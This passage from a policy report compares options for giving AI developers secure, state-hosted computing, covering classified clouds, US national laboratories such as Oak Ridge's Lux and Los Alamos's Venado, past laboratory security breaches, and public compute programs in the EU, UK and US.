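|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA cloud with Amazon, 2013 | Not public | Up to $600M over the base period | 270 days allowed | Intelligence agencies |
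| Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, 2022 | Not public | Up to $9B across four companies | Not public | Defense Department |
| Microsoft's air-gapped GPT-4, 2024 | One reused supercomputer | Not public | 18 months | About 10,000 people |
| AWS government expansion, announced in 2025 | Nearly 1.3 GW, partly unclassified | Up to $50B | Construction due to start in 2026 | Federal agencies |
| AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, 2026 | Not public | Pay for what you use | Days to set up each customer | Cleared contractors and research institutions |
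| NNSA cloud with AWS, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public | NNSA laboratories, plants and sites |
| CoreWeave and Leidos, 2026 | Depends on budgets | Not public | Not public | Intelligence and defense agencies |

### Price, delay and security

Operators do not appear to publish prices that would show how much more a classified region costs than an ordinary one. The AWS expansion is little help in estimating the difference, because it includes AWS GovCloud, which holds unclassified government data, and Amazon does not say how the money is divided. Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts, or about $38 billion per gigawatt, which is close to the $37 billion that the chip figures discussed earlier imply for a gigawatt of ordinary computing.

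The companies also discount their services to win government business. AWS is offering intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026). Low prices for agencies may therefore reflect what AWS expects to sell them later. A small AI developer would have less future business to offer in return for a discount.

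The evidence of delay is stronger. Google has approval to handle both Secret and Top Secret data, but Tom's Hardware cites a report that it has relatively little hardware inside the accredited area. Google's AI chips, which it uses for most of its Gemini training, had never run in a classified environment. Approval is therefore a poor guide to how much computing a region can provide.

Customers can cause delays too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the chip shortage is especially severe at the Pentagon and intelligence agencies, which did not budget enough in past years for buildings that can house current chips. A government that hosted startups would have to fund new buildings years ahead, without knowing how many startups would use them.

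Software also lags behind that of commercial clouds. Microsoft described a continuing "drive toward commercial parity" for its Secret regions, which implies a gap, though Oracle claims to keep its classified regions technically equal to its public cloud. AWS's description of its Top Secret cloud cites the fourth revision of the federal catalog of security controls, which NIST replaced in 2020. The page may be out of date, but an accredited system can also fall behind because its operators must justify every change. An AI developer that relies on the newest training software would notice even a few months' lag.

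No confirmed breach of a Secret or Top Secret cloud region appears to be public. This is only mildly reassuring, because audits that might reveal weaknesses are generally classified. Older classified networks have been compromised. In 2010 the Pentagon disclosed that malware from an infected flash drive had spread through its classified systems two years earlier. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with a clearance, took many secret files from the National Security Agency. Neither incident required an internet connection. The Pentagon has had decades to improve its defenses, but the security of any shared site would still depend on controlling removable drives and monitoring trusted staff.

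### Getting in

A company needs a facility clearance to rent space in a classified region, unlike in an ordinary cloud. This clearance is a government decision that the company is fit to hold classified information. Companies cannot apply by themselves; a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor them, normally because a particular contract requires access to secrets. Their employees also need personal clearances, much as a hosted developer must still vet its own staff.

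Small companies find it hard to get access to classified facilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* explains that the government approves these facilities on the basis of individual customers and contracts. Creating one takes years and often costs more than a small firm can afford. Officials with urgent needs tend to choose companies that already have access, so a newcomer struggles to win the contract that would justify its clearance. In a survey of more than 800 companies, 44 percent called access to classified environments the greatest barrier to working with the government.

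The Federation of American Scientists proposes a pilot program in which small firms and universities would share accredited rooms run by a private company. Congress supported the idea in laws for fiscal years 2018 and 2022, but little came of it.

Some sharing already happens commercially. Westway, an AWS partner, rents out accredited rooms with a ready-made connection to the Top Secret cloud. AWS says that building such access can take a company more than three years and that approved companies can get it through Westway in weeks. Elsewhere, AWS says the service cuts the time to get started by over 70 percent, and a 70 percent cut would shorten three years to almost 11 months. These are a vendor's figures and may measure different things, but they suggest that sharing a facility removes much of the delay, at least for companies the government has already approved.

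AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, which opened on June 30, 2026, comes closest to hosting private tenants. Until then, contractors generally had to build and maintain the computers for their own classified work. Amazon now lets them run that work in its Secret-East region, pay only for what they use and set up a new environment in days. Its first customer, the weapons maker Northrop Grumman, would otherwise have needed months to buy and install the hardware.

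Here, sharing does cut a private firm's facility security costs. But each customer must still belong to the National Industrial Security Program, the government's system for overseeing contractors that hold secrets, and must connect from its own secure facility. The new service therefore saves a contractor more on securing its computer room than on securing its offices and staff. AWS has also set aside up to $20 million in credits to help defense companies and research centers move to the service. The $1 billion developer from the earlier example would spend that much on computing in about a week.

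An AI startup without defense contracts would have no sponsor and no classified information to put in such a region. Its weights are private property, and US classification rules cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The government could take control of the weights to classify them, but few startups would want that.

### Scale

Classified computing has grown a great deal since 2013. The CIA contract's ceiling averages about $150 million a year for all the intelligence agencies, less than a sixth of the compute budget of a developer that spends $1 billion a year.

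The AWS expansion is much larger. At 1.2 kilowatts per chip, the rate of the GPT-4 cluster, the developer's 100,000 chips would draw about 120 megawatts, or 9 percent of the planned 1.3 gigawatts. But AWS has six government regions, two for each of its three security tiers. If it divided the new capacity equally, the developer would use more than half of one region's share of roughly 217 megawatts. AWS also spreads its Top Secret regions over several separate groups of data centers, so customers can keep working if one fails. That suits an agency's databases, but a large training run works best with all its chips close together.

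A classified region could thus host a smaller developer's training run if its operator planned for one. Fitting the run into spare capacity seems unrealistic while the agencies are short of chips.

### What a private training site could borrow

Physical separation is the easiest feature of classified clouds to copy at a site for AI developers, since a wall or a private fiber line works the same way whatever the computers inside are doing. Commercial companies have run isolated clouds for more than a decade, with cleared staff and equipment derived from their public services, so a government could hire one of them to run the site rather than learn to run it itself.

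The choice of operator would need some care because Amazon, Microsoft and Google all build their own AI models, so a small developer might have to hand its weights to a competitor's technicians. CoreWeave has a weaker conflict, though it depends heavily on a few very large customers.

The government's experience accrediting classified clouds partly carries over to secure compute for AI developers, because officials already know how to inspect an isolated data center, decide whether it is safe enough and recheck it later. But officials grant Impact Level 6 and the Top Secret approval for holding government information, and neither certifies that a site meets SL5.

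The software procedures used in classified cloud regions would suit AI developers poorly. Operators bring in finished products and approve changes in batches, whereas engineers may alter training code many times a day. Taking things out is also hard, because anything leaving could contain a secret. This rarely bothers agencies, but a startup that wants to sell its model would need a quick and predictable way to get the weights out.

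The entry rules would have to change most. A government could ask an experienced operator to build a region with the same walls, networks and cleared technicians, but admit developers according to how dangerous their models are. The government would need a new kind of approval for private, unclassified work that a foreign state would like to steal. Washington Technology describes AWS Secret Cloud for Industry as a "yearslong effort" with two defense agencies, even though its customers already held clearances and followed the same security rules. Approval could easily take longer for companies that have no clearances and don't follow those rules.

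## The record of US national laboratories as hosts for companies

A company needs a government sponsor to enter a classified cloud, but for many years the US Department of Energy has let companies without clearances run their own work on government computers. Its 17 national laboratories house some of the fastest machines in the world. Three of them work on nuclear weapons, so the laboratories also have long experience guarding secrets from foreign states. Nevo's plan for a state-owned SL5 site borrows the laboratories' operating model. But companies use the laboratories' open machines, which have ordinary federal security, while the heavily protected machines serve the weapons program.

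### How a company gets time

The Department of Energy runs its main scientific computers as "user facilities". Under its *ASCR Facilities Management Plan* (2023), these facilities admit users regardless of nationality or employer, and reviewers award time on the merit of the proposed work. Users who intend to publish their results pay nothing. Users who want to keep their results secret pay the full cost of what they use, a policy called cost recovery. Oak Ridge National Laboratory also offers companies joint research agreements and paid work by its staff.

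| Route | Price | Results | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary award | Free | Public | Up to 20,000 node-hours on Oak Ridge's Frontier; apply at any time |
| Leadership Computing Challenge | Free | Public | Must fit the department's priorities; one call a year |
| INCITE | Free | Public | Must normally be able to use at least 20 percent of a machine; one call a year |
| Proprietary use | Full cost, in advance | Private | Title and scope of the work can become public |
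| Cooperative research agreement | Negotiated | Negotiated | Joint work with laboratory scientists |
| Strategic partnership project | Sponsor pays | Negotiated | Laboratory staff do the work |

A node is one of the many linked computers that make up a supercomputer. Each of Frontier's has four AI chips.

AI developers cannot use the free routes to train a model whose weights they want to keep secret. Under Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *User Agreements*, free users may bring private data and software only if none of the output needs protection, and an AI developer's output is the model's weights. A developer that wants to keep its weights secret must therefore pay, and at Argonne National Laboratory it would draw on the smallest pool of computing time. *Aurora Experiences and ALCF Update* (Martin, 2025) reports that INCITE gets 60 percent of the hours there, the Leadership Computing Challenge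 30 percent and the discretionary program 10 percent. Proprietary projects share the discretionary hours with early science runs and preparation for the larger programs.

Paying customers cannot keep their work completely secret. The *Proprietary User Agreement* (2016) of NERSC, the department's computing center in Berkeley, allows the public release of the title and scope of a paying customer's work. Oak Ridge reviews the project description in every application for compliance with export controls, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Industry Principal Investigator's Agreement* (2024). Neither rule exposes the weights, but a foreign intelligence service could use information released under the first to learn which startup was training a model and where.

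The annual calls are slow by the standards of the AI industry. The latest Leadership Computing Challenge had opened by November 21, 2025 (insideHPC, *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals*, 2025). Its awards run from July 1 to June 30, so applicants waited more than seven months between the call and their first hour of computing time. Applications for 2026 INCITE time closed on June 16, 2025.

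Department of Energy policy also bars the laboratories from taking paid work for outside sponsors that competes directly with private companies. The Government Accountability Office found in 2013 that the department had not ensured that the laboratories consistently met its requirements for sponsored work. The bar on competition would matter to a state host because renting ordinary compute to startups competes with cloud providers. Renting SL5 compute would not, at least until a cloud provider sells it.

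### Which companies came

The best public figures on industry use are old. Oak Ridge's Titan, then the world's second-fastest computer, hosted 34 industrial projects in 2014, according to AIwire's *Giving Businesses Access to the World's No. 2 Supercomputer* (2016). They used 263 million hours, or 6 percent of the machine's time. The number of projects rose to 43 in 2015, and the users ranged from General Motors and SpaceX to a software startup. Review took 30 days for a small project and up to five months for a large one.

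Companies that wanted secrecy could pay about 3.2 cents per core-hour, but none did in the program's first seven years. Price probably wasn't the reason, since the average project in 2014 would have cost roughly $250,000 at that rate, which is little to a company like General Motors. More likely, companies whose work had to stay secret never applied. AI developers who want to protect their weights belong to that group, so the program's success with industry is weak evidence about whether they would apply.

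The program also had a different purpose from supplying the computing capacity that small AI developers often lack. Its director told AIwire that companies should not come just because they had run out of their own capacity. She wanted problems that no firm could solve internally, and projects that lasted six to twelve months.

### Whether anyone has trained a frontier model there

No company has publicly reported training a proprietary frontier-scale model at a national laboratory. The closest case is the RedPajama-INCITE family of language models, which the startup Together and several research groups trained on 3,072 chips of Oak Ridge's Summit machine under an INCITE award and released for anyone to download in 2023. The largest had 7 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models of the time. Oak Ridge researchers have also split a trillion-weight model across about 3,000 of Frontier's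 chips to measure speed, but they did not train it to completion.

The laboratories' machines were once big enough to train a leading AI model. Frontier, which opened in 2022, has 37,888 AI chips, more than the 25,000 in the cluster that trained GPT-4. But a laboratory divides a machine among many users, and each share is small by industry standards. The largest discretionary award on Frontier equals 48 minutes of computing for the developer in the earlier example, which spends $1 billion a year and has about 100,000 chips. The entire year's Leadership Computing Challenge time on Frontier, an estimated 20 million node-hours for 2025–26, equals about 33 days of that developer's computing, and the department splits it among many projects. These comparisons count all chips as equal, which overstates the value of time on Frontier because its chips are several years old.

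### Lux

Oak Ridge's new AI machine, Lux, is the closest US equivalent to government-hosted compute for private developers. The government hosts it and laboratory staff run it. Half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year are for paying customers who keep their results, and the other half go to the Genesis Mission. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, Lux has more than 4,000 AMD chips and entered the list of the world's fastest computers at number 14 in November 2026.

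AMD invested in the machine alongside the department and receives part of the paid half for its own testing and to offer to partners. Converge Digest's *HPE to Build Discovery Supercomputer and Lux AI Cluster for ORNL* puts the combined public and private money in Lux and a larger successor at $1 billion. The arrangement brought in current chips quickly. Oak Ridge announced Lux in October 2025, and *ORNL, AMD and HPE deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers, Discovery and Lux* gave early 2026 as the planned deployment date. AMD later expected the first funded projects to start in October 2026, which would be about a year after the announcement, even with some delay.

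Paid projects on Lux last from six months to five years and can start in any month, so companies don't have to wait for an annual call. The minimum purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months, or about 40 nodes running continuously. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, this would cost $4.2 million, which a funded startup could afford. Five such customers would fill the paid half of Lux, before subtracting AMD's share.

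Lux is too small to train a frontier model today. Its theoretical peak is 20 billion billion low-precision operations a second. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take the whole machine 12 days at that peak and perhaps five weeks at a realistic third of it. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and estimates for the largest models of 2025 are more than ten times higher. Training one of those would occupy all of Lux for about a year, or the paid half alone for about two. Fine-tuning an existing model, or training a specialized one for biology or materials, would fit comfortably.

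Lux's security is the larger obstacle. Like Frontier, Lux uses the Department of Energy's Moderate controls, the middle of three levels that federal agencies assign to unclassified systems according to the harm a breach would do. The controls are strong enough for export-controlled data, and Oak Ridge plans to add an enhanced version for weapons-related technical data and medical records. Nobody has publicly rated Lux on RAND's security scale, but baselines like this predate concern about model weights and do not include full isolation or hardware limits on outgoing data. A tenant would get a good price and helpful engineers but would still need to worry about attacks by a capable state.

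### The classified machines

The weapons laboratories have the physical protection that Lux lacks. StorageNewsletter's *SC25* (2025) reported that Lawrence Livermore's El Capitan topped the world supercomputer ranking in November 2025, and the reference site PolicyRisk describes its work as mainly classified nuclear weapons missions. Livermore keeps open science separate from secret work by running it on a smaller companion machine, Tuolumne.

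People who use the classified machines need an Energy Department clearance and a reason tied to the laboratories' national security work. Company employees get in as suppliers and contractors, but no public program allocates time there for a company's own products. The hardware also may not suit AI developers, because weapons simulations depend on high-precision arithmetic and AI training mostly uses low precision. Reuters' *As chip industry chases AI, US national labs look to newcomers* (2026) quotes the manager of Sandia's computing team, who is worried about finding suitable chips now that Nvidia and AMD design mainly for AI. An SL5 training site would need its own chips and could not borrow time from the weapons program.

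| Machine | Laboratory | AI chips | Late 2026 | Companies' own projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | 37,888 | Running | Free if published, at cost if secret |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | Over 4,000 | Running | Half the hours for paid use |
| Arco | Idaho | Not public | Running | Nuclear energy research |
| El Capitan | Livermore | About 44,000 | Running | No |
| Venado | Los Alamos | 2,560 | Running, classified network | No |
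| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | Not public | Due in 2027 and 2028 | Not announced |

### OpenAI's model on Venado

In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 Nvidia processors that had opened the year before. OpenAI named Microsoft as a partner in the deployment in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*. The laboratory then moved Venado to a classified network. In August, seven months after the announcement, Venado was running OpenAI's o3, which had been on sale to the public for four months. By comparison, Microsoft took 18 months to put GPT-4 into its air-gapped cloud.

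Researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share the system. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025) lists uses such as studying how plutonium ages and developing safeguards against biological threats. OpenAI employees with security clearances review proposed uses and advise on safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*.

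Venado is on a classified network, so the model's weights have to be there too. OpenAI, a leading developer, was therefore willing to put a current model on a computer that the state controls, which is some evidence that companies would not refuse on principle. But as with the models on classified clouds, OpenAI brought a finished model rather than training one there, and it kept its own copy to sell elsewhere, so it saved nothing on its own security. A startup that trained its only model at Los Alamos would have to trust the laboratory with much more, including its code, training data and unreleased weights.

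Other companies' AI has also been used on open machines. According to MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*, Oak Ridge researchers connected Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves code, to Frontier to speed up scientific software. Here too, the company supplied AI for a problem the laboratory wanted to solve.

### The Genesis Mission

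The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, has greatly expanded the Department of Energy's dealings with AI companies. It aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Within weeks, 24 organizations had signed collaboration agreements, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with young firms such as Periodic Labs and Radical AI, which use AI to discover materials.

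Most of the resources flow from the companies to the government. The Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments in July, and by October 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The companies set the prices of their own credits, so their real cost is probably lower. Still, the total is about eight times the $293 million the department offered research teams in the Genesis Mission's main funding round.

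A smaller developer can join one of these teams, and companies made up the largest group in the first 278 awards. The teams usually own their inventions. But the projects are about science, and the department has not said that any agreement includes secure training for a company's own commercial model.

*Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model* (GovCIO Media, 2026) quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright describing the new approach as "let's make a business deal that works for industry and government", in contrast to "a long process". Judging by Lux, this works for a chip company with hundreds of millions of dollars to invest. A startup has much less to bargain with, whereas peer reviewers in the slow calls for proposals at least judge its proposal by the same criteria as General Motors'.

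Congressional funding is less certain. Both chambers rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate committee proposed at most $467.8 million for Genesis work, and in late November the laboratories were operating on temporary funding that would expire on December 11. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, said it was "limited by funding". A developer that planned a two-year research program around a government host would share this risk.

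The laboratories are adding machines. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build the Mission and Vision supercomputers at Los Alamos with Nvidia's newest chips, with full deployment in 2027 and 2028, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026). In November 2026 Idaho National Laboratory's computing center became a user facility for nuclear energy research. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that it is open to industry, with no-cost access and a new AI machine called Arco. A company that designs reactors can use the center, but a general AI developer would have no obvious reason to.

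The department also offers AI companies land. The sites it chose in 2025 for private data centers include Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Savannah River and Paducah. The department acts as a landlord there, and a neighboring laboratory's guards and clearances do not extend to the tenant's servers unless the lease provides for it.

### What the auditors found

Large construction projects are the department's weakest point. GAO has kept the department's management of contracts and big projects on its list of high-risk federal programs since 1990. NNSA's uranium processing plant in Tennessee was supposed to cost $6.5 billion and open in 2025, but it is now expected to cost more than $10 billion, with construction running into the 2030s. A data center is a much simpler building, but an SL5 site would also need the kind of security that slows nuclear projects.

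Computer projects have usually gone better, but Argonne's Aurora was an exception. The lab announced the machine in 2015 for delivery in 2018. Intel then dropped the planned chip, the department ordered a far more powerful design, and researchers got full access only in January 2025. That delay would have ended most startups counting on the machine.

Auditors have criticized routine security management more than physical defenses. In 2022 GAO found that NNSA and its contractors had not fully put in place basic practices for managing cybersecurity risk, and that some contractors did not think they were responsible for checking their subcontractors' security. In 2023 it reported that the Department of Energy's program against insider threats was still incomplete more than eight years after it began. Such a program matters a great deal to a host, because physical defenses do not stop outsiders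 from bribing employees. The department's Inspector General reviews the unclassified networks every year and keeps finding unpatched software and weak access controls.

### Security failures at the laboratories

The most damaging theft in the laboratories' history happened at their most isolated site. During the Second World War, Los Alamos was a fenced town where censors read residents' mail. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked there, gave the Soviet Union detailed plans of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet test, in 1949, used a close copy. Fuchs had passed his screening and was authorized to see what he stole. The equivalent at an AI developer would be an authorized employee passing on an algorithmic insight.

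Later cases have often involved trusted staff and portable storage. In the 1990s Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, copied nuclear weapons codes from the classified network to an unclassified one and to tapes. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts, none of them espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one. A presidential advisory board titled its 1999 report on the Energy Department *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*, and Congress then created the National Nuclear Security Administration to take over the weapons laboratories. In 2006 police on a drug call found classified Los Alamos documents in the trailer of a contractor's former employee.

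Scientists who leave legally can also take knowledge with them. In 2022, Strider Technologies, a private intelligence firm, counted at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and later joined research programs in China. Most of them probably broke no law.

Unclassified networks are easier to attack from outside than classified ones. Oak Ridge cut off its internet access in 2011 after employees clicked on links in fake emails and attackers stole data. In July 2025 hackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to reach some NNSA systems, though the Department of Energy said the damage was minimal. No remote break-in to a classified weapons computer appears to have been publicly reported.

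These cases weaken the argument that a laboratory would be a safe host, but the comparison with private developers is uneven. Auditors publish their findings on the laboratories, and Congress holds hearings on lapses such as missing disks, while AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to disclose. The laboratories' failures have also accumulated over eight decades, compared with a few years for the leading AI firms. On the evidence so far, a weapons laboratory's classified side is probably harder for a foreign state to break into than any commercial AI company, and its unclassified side may be no harder to break into than a good commercial cloud.

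At a shared site with ten competing tenants, one company's missing drive could also halt the training runs of the other nine. In 2004, Los Alamos staff reported two classified disks missing, and the director stopped nearly all work at the laboratory. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed. GAO reported cost estimates for the shutdown that ranged from $121 million to $370 million.

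## The record of public AI computing in the EU, the UK and the US

The US national laboratories admit companies, but they mainly do government science. Several other public programs exist mainly to give domestic researchers and startups computing power they could not otherwise afford. Their users are much more like the smaller developers that secure compute is meant for. These programs show whether such firms use chips that a government offers, and how much security a government provides when its main goal is access.

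### The EU's AI Factories

The EU runs the largest of these programs through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a body that buys supercomputers together with participating countries. In 2024 the EU amended EuroHPC JU's regulation to allow AI Factories, supercomputing centers with AI chips and staff who help firms use them. EuroHPC JU opened two calls for applications that September, one for centers that already hosted its machines and one for centers that wanted to buy or upgrade a machine for AI (EuroHPC JU, 2024). By July 2026 it was setting up 19 AI Factories and 13 smaller branches that help startups for free, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026). Some of the 19 are still under construction.

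The most powerful of these machines, JUPITER in the German town of Jülich, has about as many chips as the cluster that trained GPT-4, and its chips are newer. Startups and small firms can apply for free time on the machines. EuroHPC JU gives beginners up to 5,000 chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour), offers up to 50,000 on a fast track, and awards more after experts review the project. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier for Lux, 50,000 chip-hours would cost $150,000, a real help to a new company. The $1 billion developer in the earlier example, with its 100,000 chips, would use that many chip-hours in half an hour.

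European companies have trained useful models on public machines. Mistral, now one of Europe's leading AI developers, thanked the operators of the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy when it released its first model in 2023. In 2024, four small companies won an EU competition and shared 8 million chip-hours. One of them, Tilde of Latvia, trained a model with 30 billion weights for European languages. Mistral and Tilde both published the weights, so anyone could get them without theft.

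EuroHPC JU does not appear to publish the total hours that startups have used, so it is hard to tell whether these companies are typical.

### The planned gigafactories

AI Gigafactories would be at least three to four times the size of JUPITER. Their legal basis is a January 2026 amendment to the EuroHPC regulation. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) invite bids for four medium sites with at least 75,000 chips each and three large ones with at least 100,000, counted in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022. The medium sites would open with 25,000 chips and the large ones with 40,000, and all would expand later.

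EuroHPC JU buys the supercomputers in its AI Factories, but private consortia would build and run the gigafactories, at a cost of at least €4 billion to €5 billion each. The EU and national governments would be large early customers, paying for computing time over five years so that investors could count on some income.

The Commission hopes to raise more than €30 billion, with up to €10 billion from public budgets. The EU has set aside €1 billion for the opening phase, and governments must at least match it. The remaining €8 billion is uncertain because it depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* reports that the Commission originally wanted to invest €20 billion.

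At an assumed €2 per chip-hour, the first €2 billion would keep about 23,000 chips running around the clock for five years. That is roughly as many chips as the JUPITER supercomputer has, shared across the whole EU. About 44 percent of the money would initially pay for ready-made AI services, which suit public offices and small businesses that don't build models. A startup that needed thousands of chips at once would depend on the public authorities to request them, and the consortium would only have to make its best efforts to provide them.

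Bidding for the EU's AI gigafactories has been delayed repeatedly. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations* reports that a 2025 consultation drew 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries, but the proposals did not commit anyone to spending money. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reported on October 22 that no consortium had yet submitted a bid and that the Commission had moved the deadline from November 12 to December 3. The lack of bids is only weak evidence of low demand, since bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days.

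The deadline for medium sites then moved to February 4, 2027, because governments needed more time to finish their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the deadline for large sites has moved again, to December 30.

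Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, citing Politico, reports that 18 of the 27 EU member states have pledged about €3 billion in total for AI gigafactories and the other nine have pledged nothing. The Dutch government said it had no room in its budget and did not want to commit to a large advance purchase.

In November, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for digital policy, called the delay to the AI gigafactories very regrettable and said she hoped projects could start within a year, according to Diário de Notícias (*Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*). EuroHPC JU allows up to 18 months between signing a contract and opening a site. If it signs the first contracts in spring 2027, some sites may not open until autumn 2028.

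### Security as independence

The gigafactory rules are mainly meant to keep foreign governments and companies from controlling the sites. US authorities can require an American cloud company to hand over data even if the company stores it in Europe. EuroHPC JU therefore requires each consortium to have a lead company under European control. It also expects qualified staff in the EU to run the critical systems, and the site's core data to stay in the EU.

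Foreign cloud companies may rent part of a site and run it by their own rules, but the site must screen everyone who uses the chips, including those companies' customers. If a contract with a non-European customer might threaten the EU's security, a board of public officials must approve it first.

EuroHPC JU's rules against hacking are more ordinary. A site needs certification under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, or a dated plan for getting it. Big commercial clouds already have this certification. Sites must also follow NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for important services. Evaluators will also consider whether a bid offers confidential computing and separate, possibly air-gapped, zones for sensitive work, which would help a developer protect its weights. But EuroHPC JU does not require sites to handle classified information or specify what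 kind of attacker they must withstand.

Bidders have little incentive to go beyond the minimum on security. Security and customer support share one item worth 15 of the 100 technical points, and a bid can pass with 9 of the 15. The technical score makes up 40 percent of the first evaluation stage, so full marks on the item add 6 points out of 100. By the same calculation, energy efficiency is worth 4 points and contributions to European independence up to 12. Security also counts a little under other items, but a consortium that spent hundreds of millions of euros on hardening its site would gain very few points and probably lose some in the second stage, which takes price into account.

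### The UK's AI Research Resource

The UK's program began with two university supercomputers. Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025 at a cost of £225 million, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips and draws about 5 megawatts. Dawn, in Cambridge, opened with just over 1,000 Intel chips, and in January 2026 the government announced £36 million to make it six times as powerful. Researchers, startups and small firms in the UK can apply for free computing time. The AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the government, has priority access.

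In August 2024 a new UK government dropped £500 million that its predecessor had promised for the program, and another £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. In January 2025 it promised to expand the program twentyfold by 2030, and later that year it revived the Edinburgh machine. A startup that had planned its training around the previous government's promise would have had to find other chips. Twenty times Isambard-AI's chip count is about 109,000, slightly more than the $1 billion developer in the earlier example already has.

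University researchers have used Isambard-AI to adapt an open Nvidia model to Welsh, among other projects. No company appears to have reported training a proprietary frontier model there.

Isambard-AI has a "zero trust" login system, which checks every request instead of trusting anyone already on the network. This helps against stolen passwords, but nobody has publicly rated how well the machine would withstand attacks by states. It is on a university site and is meant to serve many outside users.

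### The American pilot and National Compute

The National Science Foundation launched the US National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024. The program matches researchers with time on existing public machines and with services donated by companies, so the type of chip varies by project. It has no large computer of its own. At the launch, Nvidia pledged $30 million in services and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. By mid-2025 the pilot had served more than 400 research teams. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years, but the bill to make the program permanent did not pass in the first Congress that considered it.

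The pilot is free to use, but a startup qualifies only if it already has a federal grant. It includes a secure track for research on sensitive data such as medical records. That track protects the people described in the data, whereas an AI developer mostly needs protection for the trained model.

National Compute, a new private company, wants to serve far more firms. Antena 3, again citing Politico, reported in October 2026 that the company is pooling capacity from laboratories and cloud providers into one network. Researchers, companies and agencies would pay only for what they use. The pool includes Nvidia and AMD chips and Google's AI processors. National Compute aims for 2 gigawatts by 2030 and has allocated 750 megawatts so far, some of which may not be running yet. It hopes to help small laboratories that struggle to find capacity because big providers often prefer long contracts with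 the largest AI companies.

The company also planned to donate $100 million in computing credits to the Genesis Mission. At $3 per chip-hour, the credits would pay to run the $1 billion developer's chips for two weeks.

National Compute's co-founder Anjney Midha says there should be thousands more companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, and that better access to computing would help create them. If 1,000 companies shared all 2 gigawatts equally, each would get 2 megawatts, enough for about 1,700 chips at the GPT-4 cluster's power use per chip. That is just over half the number used to train the RedPajama-INCITE models on Summit in 2023. These companies could do useful work, but they would be far from the frontier and so would add little to the race that the formal models describe. If ten companies shared the pool, each would have about 167,000 chips and could come much closer to the frontier.

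Jobs in a pool like this would also be only as secure as the provider running them. Linking separate sites into one network gives intruders more routes between them. The reported plans include no common security standard for providers. Agencies can use the company's Grid Defense program to test whether AI models are safe to adopt, but it does not protect the models from theft.

### Public and private scale

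| Program | Chips | Power | Who can use it | Price | Stated security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, the largest EU AI Factory | About 24,000 H100-equivalents | About 16 MW | Researchers, startups, small firms | Free | No public rating against states |
| One large EU gigafactory (planned) | At least 40,000 H100-equivalents, then 100,000 | At least 150 MW when complete | Screened customers, with a share for public use | Commercial; governments buy the public share | ISO 27001, NIS2, user screening |
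| Isambard-AI (UK) | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | About 5 MW | UK researchers, startups, small firms | Free | Zero-trust login |
| National AI Research Resource pilot (US) | Varies by project | No single site | US researchers; startups with federal grants | Free | Separate track for sensitive data |
| National Compute (private pool) | Nvidia, AMD and Google | 750 MW allocated | Researchers, companies, agencies | Pay for use | None reported |
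| Colossus 2 (private, xAI) | Hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips | About 946 MW | Whoever xAI admits | Not public | Not public |

At the minimum sizes in the tender, all seven gigafactories together would have 930 megawatts of computing equipment when complete, about as much as Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate for Colossus 2, a single private site. They cannot reach that size before the next EU budget starts in 2028. In their opening phase they would have between 120 and 270 megawatts in total.

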